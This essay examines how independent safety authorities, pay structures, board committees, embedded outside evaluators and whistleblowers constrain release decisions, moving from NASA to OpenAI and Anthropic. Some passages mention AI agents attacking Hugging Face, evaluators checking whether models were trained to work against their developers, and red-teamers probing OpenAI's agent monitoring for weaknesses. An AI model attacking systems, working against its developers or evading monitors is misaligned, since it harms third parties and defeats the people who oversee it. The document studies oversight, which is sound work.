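Some decisions go wrong because the people responsible for the schedule also decide whether a fault matters. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, the accident investigation board recommended that NASA leave judgements about faults to an independent technical authority. This authority would control the engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body that could grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this system, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived the restriction on Challenger's seals six times on his own authority.

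One of the board's models was the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager can't choose a technical option that the engineering authority has rejected. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been fully certified. Submarines and crew training also improved in other ways over the same period, so the drop in losses isn't all due to SUBSAFE.

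NASA set up a centre for independent testing in 2003 and gave technical authority to its chief engineer in 2005. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon moved much of that authority to the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. These departments have funding from outside the programmes they check, but they are less independent than the board wanted because the centres depend on those programmes for work.

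In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two men accepted his decision because, as he argued, the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery landed safely. The two men had no veto, but Griffin had heard their objection when he decided, whereas NASA's senior managers had not heard the engineers' objections to launching Challenger in 1986. In 2009 NASA postponed another flight by about a month because engineers wanted to know more about a faulty valve.

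The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia without the loss of a crew are weak evidence for the reform. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had 22 safe flights in a row about two times in three. In 2005 Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated the new authority. It kept risk down for a long time in about three-quarters of their runs, but in the rest it gained influence quickly and then collapsed.

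OpenAI has had a similar argument about its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that the work was divided by subject, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026). The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying self-improving AI.

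Dividing the work has advantages, because a central team can leave warnings unread, while specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra under the new arrangement, and Jain explained the decision. By the Columbia board's reasoning, the team's name matters less than whether the people who set launch dates also control its budget and can overrule it. The newspaper's report and OpenAI's denial don't establish whether they have those powers.

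A safety office can also become a faction. Suppose the lock company's engineers put the chance of a recall at 5 per cent, so launching has an expected cost of $600,000, while waiting costs $2 million. A safety chief who would lose her job after a recall, but loses nothing when sales fall, will still block the launch and leave the company an expected $1.4 million worse off. This is internal capture under the same definition used for the product chief.

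Limiting the safety chief's power with deadlines may undo the protection it provides. In 1992, Congress gave America's drug regulator, the FDA, target dates for reviewing new medicines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. It may be better to let the board overrule the safety chief in writing, as Griffin could overrule his advisers, and to record both her false alarms and the faults she missed.

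### Pay and shares

Many companies try to discourage reckless decisions by making executives repay bonuses when things go wrong. At the lock company that would not have been enough. If the product chief had to return her $200,000 bonus after a recall, she would have a 70 per cent chance of keeping it, so she could expect $140,000 from an October launch. After subtracting the $30,000 she expected to lose in later pay, she would still gain $110,000 by launching and nothing by waiting. If the company also paid the same bonus whenever the lock shipped, she would receive the full $200,000 by waiting for the repair, $90,000 more than she could expect from launching in October.

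There is good evidence from banking that a bonus of this kind changes decisions. A large American bank moved some of its loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how much they lent, and kept others on salary. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David found that officers on the new scheme made more and larger loans, and that more of their loans went bad. All the officers worked for the same bank and faced the same competitors, so the comparison comes close to separating the effect of personal stakes from that of rivalry, which was not possible in the AI cases.

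Deferring pay has mixed results. Bennett, Güntay and Unal studied 371 American bank holding companies and found that banks whose chief executives held more in pensions and deferred pay, relative to shares, fared better in the 2008 financial crisis. The contracts may not be the cause, since cautious people may prefer them or cautious boards may offer them. In an experiment with Indian loan officers, Cole, Kanz and Klapper found that rewarding profitable lending made officers examine applications more carefully, but the effect was weaker when the reward came three months later.

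Owning shares did not make bankers careful either. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and perhaps worse. Executives can also sell their shares before the trouble starts. According to Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion.

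Companies can pay executives for safety, if they can measure it. The drilling company Transocean gave its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year in which its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 people. The company called 2010 its best year for safety because its overall rate of incidents had been low. The executives later gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

For AI companies, the most direct pay reform would be to stop people who decide on a release from selling shares for a year or so afterwards. An engineer who could sell shares next month might lose money from a useful delay, but under this rule she would gain from it. However, a long wait also gives the company power over her, because she has more to lose by resigning or criticising it, as OpenAI's departing staff found before 2024.

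Executives could also disclose their outside holdings. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in 2005 by asking people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they gave even higher estimates, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Recusal is a stronger safeguard because it also stops the executive from voting. But it comes too late if the executive has already put the deal on the agenda, as Sam Altman had with Helion. It is also impractical for release decisions when nearly all the decision-makers own shares, so those decisions need some people who own none.

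### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI has a board committee that can delay a release until the company has dealt with a safety problem. The committee became independent of management in September 2024, after Altman stepped down from it. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* listed its members then as the chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter; Adam D'Angelo; retired general Paul Nakasone; and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure.

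Kolter sits on the foundation's board, not the company's, but he is allowed to attend all of the company's board meetings. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. An unused veto can still work if staff fix problems because they expect it, but outsiders can't tell whether that is happening or the committee just approves everything. The company's staff also decide much of what reaches the committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of a model's development. An internal advisory group "may" review the conclusions, and the committee oversees them.

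Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Under the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, the trust can elect and remove most of the board's directors, but it can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a release. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters through a special share. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

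The Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. That exempts Anthropic from the rule that only independent directors may choose nominees. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust structure was designed to limit the founders, but it has given one of them a role that the usual rules would have denied her. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

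The trust has chosen directors, but there is no public sign that it has removed one against the founders' wishes. Its special share also would not protect it from a staff revolt like OpenAI's in 2023.

### Outsiders inside the building

A board that learns about risks only from management has the same problem as the lock committee. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators can tell directors and the public what a company left out, but they can't block anything.

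Anthropic has gone further so far, giving six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove confidential details, and METR may publicly object. SecureBio, which is reviewing chemical and biological risks, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

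METR tested these terms within weeks, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers. That may well be true, but readers still have to take more of the assessment on trust.

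OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. It must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

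Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluators would probably need those messages or a frank conversation to find a warning that someone had kept out of the official documents.

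Who chooses and pays an inspector can matter as much as what the inspector is allowed to see. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who repeatedly reported emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was exceeding the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

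AI companies still choose their evaluators. METR is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it depends less on any one company's approval, though it still needs the companies' permission to enter. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

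The White House accord of September 2026 leaves these choices to the companies. Each signatory promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outside reviewer. The accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and nobody can enforce it in court.

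State laws do have penalties. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The sponsor dropped a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed. New York's law imposes similar duties from January 2027 and does not require outside audits either.

| Safeguard | Who appoints | Who pays | What it can block | Use so far |
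|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board | OpenAI and its foundation | A release, until OpenAI fixes a problem | Its chair won't say |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | Unclear; trustees hold no shares | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors | Has chosen directors |
| Embedded evaluators | The companies | Donors or the companies | Nothing | Tests and published reports |
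| White House accord | Each company picks its auditor | The companies | Nothing | OpenAI cites it for its evaluator programme |
| California and New York laws | State officials enforce them | Taxpayers | Nothing in advance; fines afterwards | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 |

Evaluators can also disagree in good faith, since the science is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR it was very hard to make sure test results are informative beyond the settings of the test (Jefferson Public Radio's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). Evaluators may be most useful on narrower questions. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, METR reports. After such a test, executives who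 have dismissed a warning about monitoring have less room to doubt it.

### Staff who speak up or leave

Outside inspectors depend on insiders who know where to look. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed more of them than auditors or the securities regulator had. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result.

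California's AI law protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to people in the company with the power to act. This protection does not cover outside evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI in early October 2026 showed why that could matter.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and he added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its secrets. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get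 the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its statement that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

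Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous technology needs strict rules about information, and those rules give managers a lawful reason to remove a critic. OpenAI's records might show whether it had kept other employees who broke the same rules. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut off METR, but OpenAI later signed METR as an assessor. They had better grounds for fearing that OpenAI would retreat from full access. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid outside evaluators to be safe.

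Signing a letter with many others is safer than objecting alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers, called for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, connects the letter to later pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the Hugging Face attack had already given both companies a reason to pause. OpenAI began training a more powerful model on 28 August.

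Resigning in protest can draw attention to a problem because the person gives something up. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, two senior researchers who still worked there publicly confirmed some of his warnings. Other resignations have had less effect. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned the same week, saying it was hard to let values govern actions.

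Resignations also remove the people most likely to object next time. If eight members of a team of 20 want to delay a launch and five of them resign, the objectors' share of the team falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded departures by May 2024, including two researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for leaking. Jan Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of what the company had. After he and Ilya Sutskever left, OpenAI closed the team and moved its work elsewhere.

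### What happens when a rival is about to launch

Suppose the lock company adopts all these internal reforms. With a rival about to ship, a loyal committee would still launch the faulty lock, because waiting would cost $5 million, while launching would cost an expected $3.6 million. A safety chief who can block any lock with a recall risk above 10 per cent would stop the launch, costing the company an expected $1.4 million more. After a few years of this, the board would probably weaken her veto, much as Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause.

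Suppose the two lock makers agree that neither will ship a lock with a recall risk above 10 per cent. If both comply, waiting again costs only $2 million, and a well-informed, loyal committee would wait. But if the lock company still pays its old bonus and still relies on a single summary, the product chief can report a risk of 10 per cent instead of 30. The committee sees an expected cost of $1.2 million and launches, believing it has kept the agreement. When the faults appear, the rival concludes the company cheated and ships its own unfinished lock. An inspector chosen by both companies might have prevented this, but the White House accord lets each company choose its own.
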